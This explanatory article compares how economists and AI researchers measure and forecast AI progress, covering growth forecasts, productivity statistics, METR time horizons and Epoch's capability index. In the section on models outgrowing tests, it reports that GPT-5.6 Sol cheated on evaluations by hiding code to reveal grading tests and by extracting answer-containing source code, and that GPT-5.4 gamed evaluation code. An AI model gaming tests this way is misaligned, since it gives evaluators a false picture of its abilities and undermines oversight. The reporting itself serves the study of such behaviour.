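# How economists and AI researchers measure and forecast progress in AI capability

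## What do economists and AI researchers each mean by AI progress?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) measure progress by testing what models can do, while economists look at what happens to output, wages and jobs once people use the models. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a guest commentary, collects published forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly economic growth over a decade, which range from about 0.1 to 30 percentage points. An estimate by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu is near the low end, and a model from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, is at the high end. An extra 0.1 points of growth a year would leave the economy much like today's, whereas growth of 30% a year would make it nearly fourteen times as large after ten years.

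Part of this gap arises because the two groups answer different questions. AI researchers typically forecast when a system with a given ability will first exist, while economists typically forecast when such systems will change the economy. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked. Someone who expects human-level AI by 2030 and someone who expects no major effect on labor until 2045 can both be right.

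Any growth forecast therefore combines a view about AI with a view about its spread. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public about both. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and US economic growth of 2.5% a year, half a point above the usual medium-run baseline. Based on the growth figure alone, these respondents might seem skeptical about AI. Still, the dispute cannot be explained entirely by people answering different questions. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

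### From a test score to the economy

In October 2025, the economist Tom Cunningham laid out the steps between the two kinds of forecast in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*. He arranged the data on AI's effects as a waterfall that runs from capabilities to uplift, adoption, usage and finally economic effects. An example about drafting contracts, with invented numbers, shows how much of a gain in capability can be lost between the first step and the last.

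Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. For example, a model might be tested on writing supply agreements from written instructions, and experienced lawyers might judge its draft as good as a colleague's in eight cases out of ten. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule. Cunningham's example is GDPval, which contains tasks from across the economy.

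Uplift is the gain in speed, output or quality when people work with AI, compared with working without it. Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours on a contract, four on drafting and six on finding out what the client wants and negotiating with the other side. An AI model cuts the drafting to one hour, but the lawyer needs another hour to check the result, so the contract now takes eight hours. Even if drafting and checking took no time, the contract would still take six hours unless AI also helped with the client and the negotiation. Those tasks are a bottleneck, which means work that AI does not speed up and that limits the output of the whole process.

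Now suppose that half of all law firms buy the tool, while the rest don't because they worry about confidentiality. Lawyers at the firms that have it use it for half of their contracts, and otherwise for tidying up emails. Adoption is how many firms buy the tool, and usage is what their lawyers do with it. Across all firms, the tool saves 20% × ½ × ½, or 5%, of the hours spent on contracts. Economists call the spread of a technology through firms and households diffusion. Surveys of adoption measure only part of it, since a firm can pay for a tool that its staff seldom open. For usage, Cunningham points to studies of what people ask ChatGPT and Claude to do.

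If contract work makes up 0.2% of the economy's labor costs, a 5% saving on it is 0.01% of the total. The effect of even this small saving depends on how lawyers use the time it frees. Output rises if they take on more work. If they go home early instead, output stays the same but output per hour rises. If they stay at work with less to do, neither changes.

Gains can also grow along the way. If contracts became cheaper, small companies might write down agreements they used to settle with a handshake, which would increase the volume of legal work. The time between the links is just as uncertain. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, and they contrast this with the 100 million users ChatGPT gained within two months of launch. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because user counts measure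 adoption, and the delay with electricity came after adoption had begun.

Many economic studies start from exposure, the share of an occupation's or economy's tasks that AI could speed up or perform. Estimates depend heavily on the rule for what counts as exposed. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarizes the method of analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs, who looked at 13 of 39 types of work activity and assumed that AI could handle tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. They found about two-thirds of jobs exposed to some degree. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, counts a job as exposed only if AI could automate at least half of its tasks, and finds that 42% of jobs qualify. The two figures do not contradict each other, because a job in which AI could do a fifth of the tasks counts as exposed under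 Goldman's rule but not under Penn Wharton's. Neither figure measures whether people in those jobs have used AI.

### What the economic statistics count

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis' glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)* defines GDP as the value of the final goods and services a country produces. This equals the value of everything private industry and government produce, minus the goods and services they use up in production. In the forecasts discussed here, GDP growth is the yearly change in GDP after adjusting for inflation.

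A business's contribution to GDP excludes the goods and services it uses up in production, so cheaper contracts don't raise GDP by themselves. If a refrigerator manufacturer's legal fees fall by $1,000 and its sales stay the same, the law firm's contribution to GDP drops by $1,000 and the manufacturer's rises by $1,000. GDP goes up only when someone finds another use for the lawyer's time.

AI can also improve rapidly without much effect on measured GDP. According to the newsletter Import AI, a paper by economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada gives preliminary estimates that the US AI sector produced about $250 billion of output in 2025 and that this output was growing at roughly 2,600% a year after an adjustment for quality. The economists find that conventional GDP statistics largely miss this growth. An AI researcher who tracks what a dollar of computing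 can do would describe the sector very differently from an economist who tracks spending.

Forecasts of AI's effect often concern productivity rather than GDP, and here two measures are in use. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook page defines labor productivity as output per hour worked, after inflation. Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with labor and capital combined, where capital includes machines, buildings and software. Its growth is whatever remains of output growth after a deduction for the growth of those inputs:

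TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labor's share × labor growth)

The shares are the portions of income that go to capital and to labor. Rearranging the terms shows how the two measures relate:

Labor productivity growth ≈ TFP growth + (capital's share × growth in capital per hour) + (labor's share × growth in workforce skills)

Suppose companies build data centers so fast that capital per hour worked rises by 3% in a year, and that capital's share of income is 0.4. Labor productivity then rises by about 1.2%, even with no change in total factor productivity (TFP). For the same reason, a forecast of AI's effect can give different figures for TFP and labor productivity. According to Cunningham's summary, OECD economists forecast that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual TFP growth in the United States, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to annual labor productivity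 growth.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves government, private households and nonprofit institutions out of its main productivity figures. It does so because statisticians estimate output there mostly from what the staff earn, which tends to imply little or no productivity growth. If AI helped public schools teach the same lessons in half the time, the gain would not appear directly in US business productivity figures.

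For jobs, Karger and colleagues asked about the labor force participation rate. *Labor Force Participation Rate (CIVPART)*, a page on the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED data service, gives the official definition as the percentage of the civilian population outside institutions that is working or actively looking for work. A paralegal who loses her job to AI and applies for another one leaves the rate unchanged. The rate falls when people stop looking for work, but also when the population ages, so a decline may have nothing to do with AI.

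### A higher level or a faster rate

Suppose that, over ten years, AI makes an economy 10% larger than it would otherwise have been. Growth is about 1 percentage point a year higher during that decade, then returns to its old rate, but the economy stays 10% larger. Economists call this a level effect. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate, so the gain in output keeps increasing.

The economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek worked through both cases in a 2023 essay that Cunningham also summarizes. If AI makes people who do cognitive work 30% more productive, and such work accounts for 60% of the value the economy produces, output rises by 18%. They assume this gain arrives over ten years, on top of ordinary productivity growth of 1.5% a year. Over twenty years, output would grow by about a third without AI and by just under 60% with the 18% gain. But cognitive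 workers also do research, so the economists added a scenario in which faster innovation permanently adds a percentage point to annual growth. Output then nearly doubles over the same twenty years.

A level effect looks like faster growth while it lasts. In the example, growth would run at about 3.2% for a decade, and those ten years of data alone would not show that the increase was about to stop. AI Frontiers describes electrification and computerization as large one-time gains after which growth settled. Whether AI follows the same pattern depends largely on whether it can speed up discovery as well as production.

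Small differences in a growth rate become large ones when they persist, as the arithmetic for an economy that starts at 100 shows.

| Growth a year | Size after ten years | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 122 | 35 |
| 4% | 148 | 18 |
| 10% | 259 | 7 |
| 30% | 1,379 | 2.6 |

Two percent is close to the official US baseline. Four percent is roughly what the experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect if AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The fastest-growing East Asian economies reached rates a little above 10% in their peak years. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) defines explosive growth, shown in the last row, as world output rising by more than 30% a year.

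Acemoglu's estimate of 0.71% is the total gain in TFP over ten years, while the 18% in one of Korinek's scenarios is the growth of output in a single year. AI Frontiers compares the two directly and calls this a 25-fold difference. Acemoglu's estimate works out to about 0.07 percentage points a year, so the ratio between the annual figures is more than 200, even before allowing for the difference between TFP and GDP.

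### Why "AGI" is a poor shared term

Many forecasts give a date for "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "transformative AI". The definitions in use, which Sarma and colleagues list, fall at different points along Cunningham's chain. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, a definition based on capability that doesn't refer to the economy. They score models across ten domains, such as reasoning and memory, and gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often translate this into an economic result, a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

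The tenfold definition of transformative AI already includes faster growth, so it is circular to ask whether such AI would speed up growth. The definition also makes forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive hard to interpret. An economist who thinks it very unlikely by 2035 may expect models to be weak, or may expect excellent models that hospitals, courts and builders are slow to adopt.

The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter falls between the economists' and AI researchers' meanings. It describes AI that can perform "most economically valuable work" at or above human level, which is a capability defined in terms of economic value. The phrase doesn't specify which tasks count or how many make up "most". The standard may also change over time. For example, if AI made translation almost free, translation would make up a smaller share of paid work.

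Survey answers can depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the "full automation of labor", which many readers would take for the same event, it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues use the survey's term "high-level machine intelligence" inconsistently. In their summary, it means outperforming humans at every task, but a later chapter describes it as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar.

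Karger and colleagues avoided the problem by describing abilities. In their middle scenario for 2030, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person five days. An ability counts only if AI exercises it as cheaply and reliably as people do today, which is a stricter test than a good benchmark score. They told respondents that the scenarios concerned capability and that regulation or social norms might delay its use, and they asked about GDP separately. Cunningham suggests doing something similar with the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Economists could then forecast what happens once AI can do a task that takes a person a month, without first agreeing on whether such a system is AGI.

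## How do AI researchers measure capability growth, and how fast is it?

AI researchers mostly compare models by their benchmark scores, but a benchmark can only measure progress for a while. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, the benchmark is saturated, and a better model cannot score noticeably higher. On a benchmark hard enough to distinguish between today's models, older models all score close to zero. So no single benchmark covers the period from GPT-2 in 2019 to the models of 2026.

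Two measures get around this. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) publishes time horizons, which rate tasks by how long they take people. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They started with 170 tasks that a computer can score, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people between one second and 30 hours. A three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

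Professionals with about five years' experience on average then spent a total of 2,529 hours attempting the tasks. METR counts only successful attempts and takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If one engineer needs 30 minutes and another two hours, the task counts as one hour long. METR had no human timings for 21 tasks and estimated their length itself.

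Each model attempted each task about eight times, using software that let it run commands and see the results. Every attempt counted as either a success or a failure. Where a task had a graded score, the researchers set the pass mark at roughly the level a skilled person reaches. They then fitted a curve for each model that relates its success rate to the logarithm of the human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

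Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

Suppose a model has an h of 60 minutes and a β of 1. The formula then reduces to 60 / (60 + t), which gives the model a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its one-hour 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

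A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people an hour, not to how long the model works on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks new results. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's first set of tasks. On tasks of about that length, it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

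### How fast the horizon has grown

In the original study, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. It doubled every 207 days on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The researchers trust this growth rate more than any single model's horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon together and changes the growth rate little.

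In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and measured 14 models again. The new set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The table shows some of the results. It also includes a later figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) cites from METR's tracking page in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

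| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

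On March 3, 2026, between the January results and Lee's article, METR corrected a mistake in the regularization of its curves. Regularization is a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following the noise in the data too closely. According to METR's March note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, the correction lowered time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The January figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are therefore probably a little high, though the error is small compared with their confidence intervals.

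The doubling time depends on the starting year and on the set of tasks.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Yearly growth at the 1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Growth since 2024 has been faster than the long-run average on both sets of tasks, but its exact speed is uncertain. The rate since 2024 is based on fewer than a dozen record-setting models. Changing the tasks alone shortened the measured doubling time since 2023 by more than a month, because it lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that METR had measured on both sets. A doubling on the old scale corresponded to about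 a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so joining the two series without an adjustment creates some false acceleration.

The time a task takes people may also be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from the results of 26 models instead of assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks of two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, and Lee gives 40 minutes for o1, released that December. Much of the growth in 2024 was therefore in the range where gains are easier, which may account for part of the apparent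 acceleration. It can't explain the growth since then, because horizons were already above half an hour.

### When models outgrow the test

To find a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and longer ones that it can't. If a model solves nearly all of the longest tasks, METR can hardly tell whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200. Lee notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which is why its interval extends to 66 hours. The lengths of the long tasks are also the least reliable, because METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

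Harder tasks would help, but timing people on them takes many hours. If two specialists each attempted fifty 32-hour tasks, the work would take 3,200 hours, more than all the human attempts in the original study combined.

Some models also cheat. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. By METR's definition, a model cheats if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in an early submission to reveal the tests METR would use to grade the final one. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

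The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts. METR usually counts them as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. When it counted them as successes, the horizon was more than 270 hours. When it left them out, the estimate was 71 hours, but several of the most informative long tasks then had no data, and the confidence interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

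Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model that would have solved the task honestly without the loophole. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, and judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Cheating had affected scores before, though not by as much. Smith's partly AI-generated news report, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives the earlier GPT-5.4's score as 5.7 hours under the usual rule and 13 hours if its exploits counted as successes.

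METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented new evaluations of public models on November 20, 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

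If those second-hand figures are right and the trend continues, models would reach a horizon of one working month in the spring of 2027, about seven months after GPT-6 Astra's release. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated a slower trend and forecast that models would reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Such extrapolations assume that longer tasks measure the same ability as shorter ones.

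### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

The ECI doesn't use human times. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out the method behind it, which estimates how capable the models are and how hard the benchmarks are at the same time. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

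The function σ is the same S-shaped curve METR uses, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope is how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is lower for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions.

To see how this deals with saturation, suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 1 and a hard one 2.5, both with a slope of 2.

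| Model's capability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 73% | 12% |
| 2.5 | 95% | 50% |
| 3.5 | 99% | 88% |

Each model is one unit better than the last. On the easy benchmark, the second step raises the score by only four percentage points, while on the hard one each step raises it by 38. Someone who saw only the easy benchmark would think progress had nearly stopped.

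Ho and colleagues knew only the scores, so they used a computer to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together came closest to reproducing them. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be placed on one scale if other models were tested on both benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so the researchers fixed them by giving an old benchmark called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI converts the results to larger numbers for the public index.

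On the original scale, the best models gained 0.55 units a year (confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The method doesn't assume steady progress, because the calculation doesn't use release dates. The scores also track time horizons fairly closely. Among models with both measurements, each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponded to an increase of about five ECI points.

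Epoch AI has scored GPT-4 at 126, o1 at 142 and GPT-5 at 150 on the public index. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, the latest leader with a published score. Claude Fable 5.1 has 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol has 162. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

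A lead of two points means little, because all the values are estimated together and a new model or benchmark can change every other score. For example, Epoch AI has published both 166 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra. There is also little evidence of how hard the newest benchmarks are, because few models do well on them at first. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

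### Has progress sped up?

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year instead of 8. The timing fits the faster growth in METR's horizons, which makes it less likely that METR's change of tasks is the only cause of that growth.

The acceleration may be confined to certain skills, however. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures that rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, so companies can train models on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions. Epoch AI found no acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, which gives models no external tools. But it had only about a year of data from before the change, too little to rule out a speed-up there.

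Since then, the public frontier has advanced at a fairly steady rate, which Epoch AI estimates at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen at a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found a sharper change inside Anthropic. Scores on the company's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI that helps with research, and ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computation used to build a model.

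In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam objects that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the gain. A company that is catching up can improve faster than the frontier for a while, so the finding about Anthropic doesn't imply that AI as a whole is now progressing twice as fast as before.

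### What the measures leave out

A single ECI score hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. In Jaeho Lee's separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, GPT-6 Astra has 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. The index also covers only abilities that have benchmarks. METR measures its horizons on an even narrower range of work and expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

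Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are too unrealistic to support conclusions about jobs. He quotes METR's own list of how they differ from ordinary work. Because a computer scores every task, few are open-ended or call for value judgments. None involves coordinating or competing with others, few require the model to use scarce resources well, and few punish mistakes. In a contract negotiation, the other side has its own interests, a careless concession can be costly, and no computer can determine whether the final agreement is good.

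Kwa and colleagues tested whether such differences matter by rating their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as novelty or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This suggests messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth. Even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically, so the test can't show how fast AI is improving at work that isn't.

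The people METR timed were also new to each task, so they took longer than an insider would. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long to solve real problems from METR's own code as the staff who maintained it. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. A two-hour horizon may therefore correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of work for someone who knows the project.

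Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A model with a horizon of a working week should complete well over half of the tasks in both groups. Success rates ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

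Naam calculates from such data that the 80% horizon on real research tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Given the contractors' times, lack of context could explain much of this difference, but probably not all of it. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict. The success rates have risen quickly since March, when they were 23% for the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% for the longer ones. iXBT notes that OpenAI's staff may have given the agents different work as the agents improved, so neither trend is a clean measure of the models.

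METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, although METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

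## Should progress be counted in index points, hours of work or dollars?

AI progress appears steady when measured by the ECI but accelerating when measured by METR's time horizon. The best ECI score rises by a similar number of points each year, so its graph is nearly a straight line. Time horizons double every few months, so their graph in hours curves steeply upward. Someone who saw only the ECI would probably expect steady improvement, while someone who saw only the time horizons might expect AI to take on year-long projects within a few years.

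### One trend on two scales

The two graphs can describe the same progress. If the ECI rises 15 points a year and the horizon doubles every four months, the horizon doubles once for every five points. Ho and colleagues found about the same ratio among models with both measurements. The table shows an imaginary series of models that starts with an ECI score of 150 and a horizon of four hours.

| Year | ECI | Time horizon |
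|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 4 hours |
| 1 | 165 | 32 hours |
| 2 | 180 | 256 hours |
| 3 | 195 | 2,048 hours (about a year of full-time work) |

Every row satisfies the same equation:

ECI = 140 + 5 × log₂(horizon in hours)

The logarithm comes from METR's curve-fitting formula, in which ln h plays the same role as capability C in Epoch AI's formula. METR therefore estimates the logarithm of the horizon and then converts it to hours. When graphed, the logarithm also rises in a nearly straight line.

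How big an advance looks depends heavily on the scale. METR's corrected estimates put the horizon at 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later. Measured in hours, that update was a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. On the logarithmic scale, it was about 1.3 doublings, or between six and seven ECI points. Even allowing for the wide confidence intervals, the logarithmic measure seems closer to what people usually mean by "more capable".

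The time people take on a task can also differ by large multiples without a matching difference in ability. The contractors who worked on METR's own code took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, but few people would call the staff 18 times as capable. Hours make more sense as a measure of labor than of ability. An employer pays about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task, so a model that can do the longer task may save the employer eight times as much.

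### What survives a change of scale

On a thermometer, the step from 10°C to 20°C is the same size as the step from 20°C to 30°C, but the steps between exam marks can differ in size. A student with six correct answers out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one with four, but not 50% better, and going from four to six may be much easier than going from eight to ten.

The ECI looks more like a thermometer, because it estimates distances between models. But those distances depend on the curve that Ho and colleagues chose. Suppose someone replaces each model's capability C with K = e^C and each benchmark's difficulty D with Q = e^D. The formula for the predicted score becomes:

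score = K^α / (K^α + Q^α)

The new scale and the original give exactly the same prediction for every model on every benchmark. On the original scale, the best models gained 0.55 units a year, which is linear growth. On the new scale, they improved by 73% a year, which is exponential growth. Because the predictions are identical, no benchmark result can show which scale is right. Even if one could, the scale would measure how likely models are to answer benchmark questions correctly, which is related to general capability but not the same thing. General capability therefore has no natural unit, and there may be no fact about whether it is growing linearly or exponentially.

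Several useful comparisons don't depend on the unit. If one model ranks above another, it does so on every scale that keeps models in the same order. The same is true of delays. If a developer matches a rival's best score nine months later, the delay is nine months whether the score is in points, hours or another unit.

Extrapolations depend more on the choice of unit. In the imaginary series above, the horizon rises from four hours to 32 in the first year. A forecaster who expects the same gain in the second year would predict a horizon of 60 hours if the gain is measured in hours, but 256 hours if it is measured in ECI points.

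Changing the scale can remove a gradual acceleration. The curve in hours, for example, becomes a straight line on a logarithmic graph. But a smooth change of scale can't remove a sudden bend, because the ratio between the speeds just before and just after the bend stays the same. So the choice between points and hours can't explain why progress on both measures sped up in 2024.

Steady improvement could still look like a speed-up if models moved from tests of single steps to tests of problems with many steps. Suppose a model's chance of getting a single step right rises from 90% to 95%. Its score rises by five percentage points on a test of single steps, but from 35% to 60% on a test whose problems each require ten correct steps. Around 2024, developers began to train models to reason through problems with many steps, and researchers wrote more benchmarks made up of such problems. METR's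 tasks likewise run from single steps that take seconds to projects that take hours. The ECI estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, which should correct for the change in tests, but only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. The agreement between the ECI and METR is therefore weaker evidence of acceleration than agreement between unrelated tests would be.

### When a gap both grows and shrinks

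The scale also affects whether a developer seems to be catching up with the leaders. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a leading developer that triples its investment in training compute every year with a rival on a fixed budget. Both gain 1.36-fold a year from cheaper hardware and 2.8-fold from better algorithms and data. The rival's effective compute, meaning its computation adjusted for these gains, grows 3.8-fold a year, while the leader's grows 11.4-fold.

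The researchers call a metric "meek" if the gap between two such developers eventually closes, and "mighty" if it doesn't. In symbols, if P(C) is the performance that a model reaches with effective compute C, then P is meek when

P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀) → 0 as t increases

for any growth factors b > a > 1 and any starting compute C₀. Here a would be 3.8 and b would be 11.4. Any metric with a ceiling is meek, because both developers end up close to the ceiling. A metric without one is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), provided its growth is reasonably regular. That is very slow, since log(log C) rises by the same small amount each time compute is squared.

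The table applies the paper's constants to two of METR's measures, assuming that the leader's 50% horizon doubles every seven months and that both developers start at the same level when GPT-4 comes out.

| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's horizon | Rival's horizon | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Rival's success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
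| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 8 | 1,325 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |
| 12 | 154,000 hours | 248 hours | over 99.9% | 99% |

The gap in horizons keeps growing, while the gap in success rates grows to 33 percentage points by the fourth year and then shrinks to less than one point. Both patterns come from the same curve, so neither is a mistake. The numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not a forecast.

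In this model, the rival takes t years to make the progress that the leader makes in 0.55 × t years. On both metrics, the rival is 1.8 years behind after four years and 5.4 years behind after twelve. A shrinking gap in success rates therefore doesn't mean that the rival's lag in years is shrinking.

Which gap matters depends on what users gain from a higher score. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. Once both models almost always get it right, she has little reason to pay for the better one. The other wants to give the AI the longest projects she can, so the leader's model becomes more and more valuable to her.

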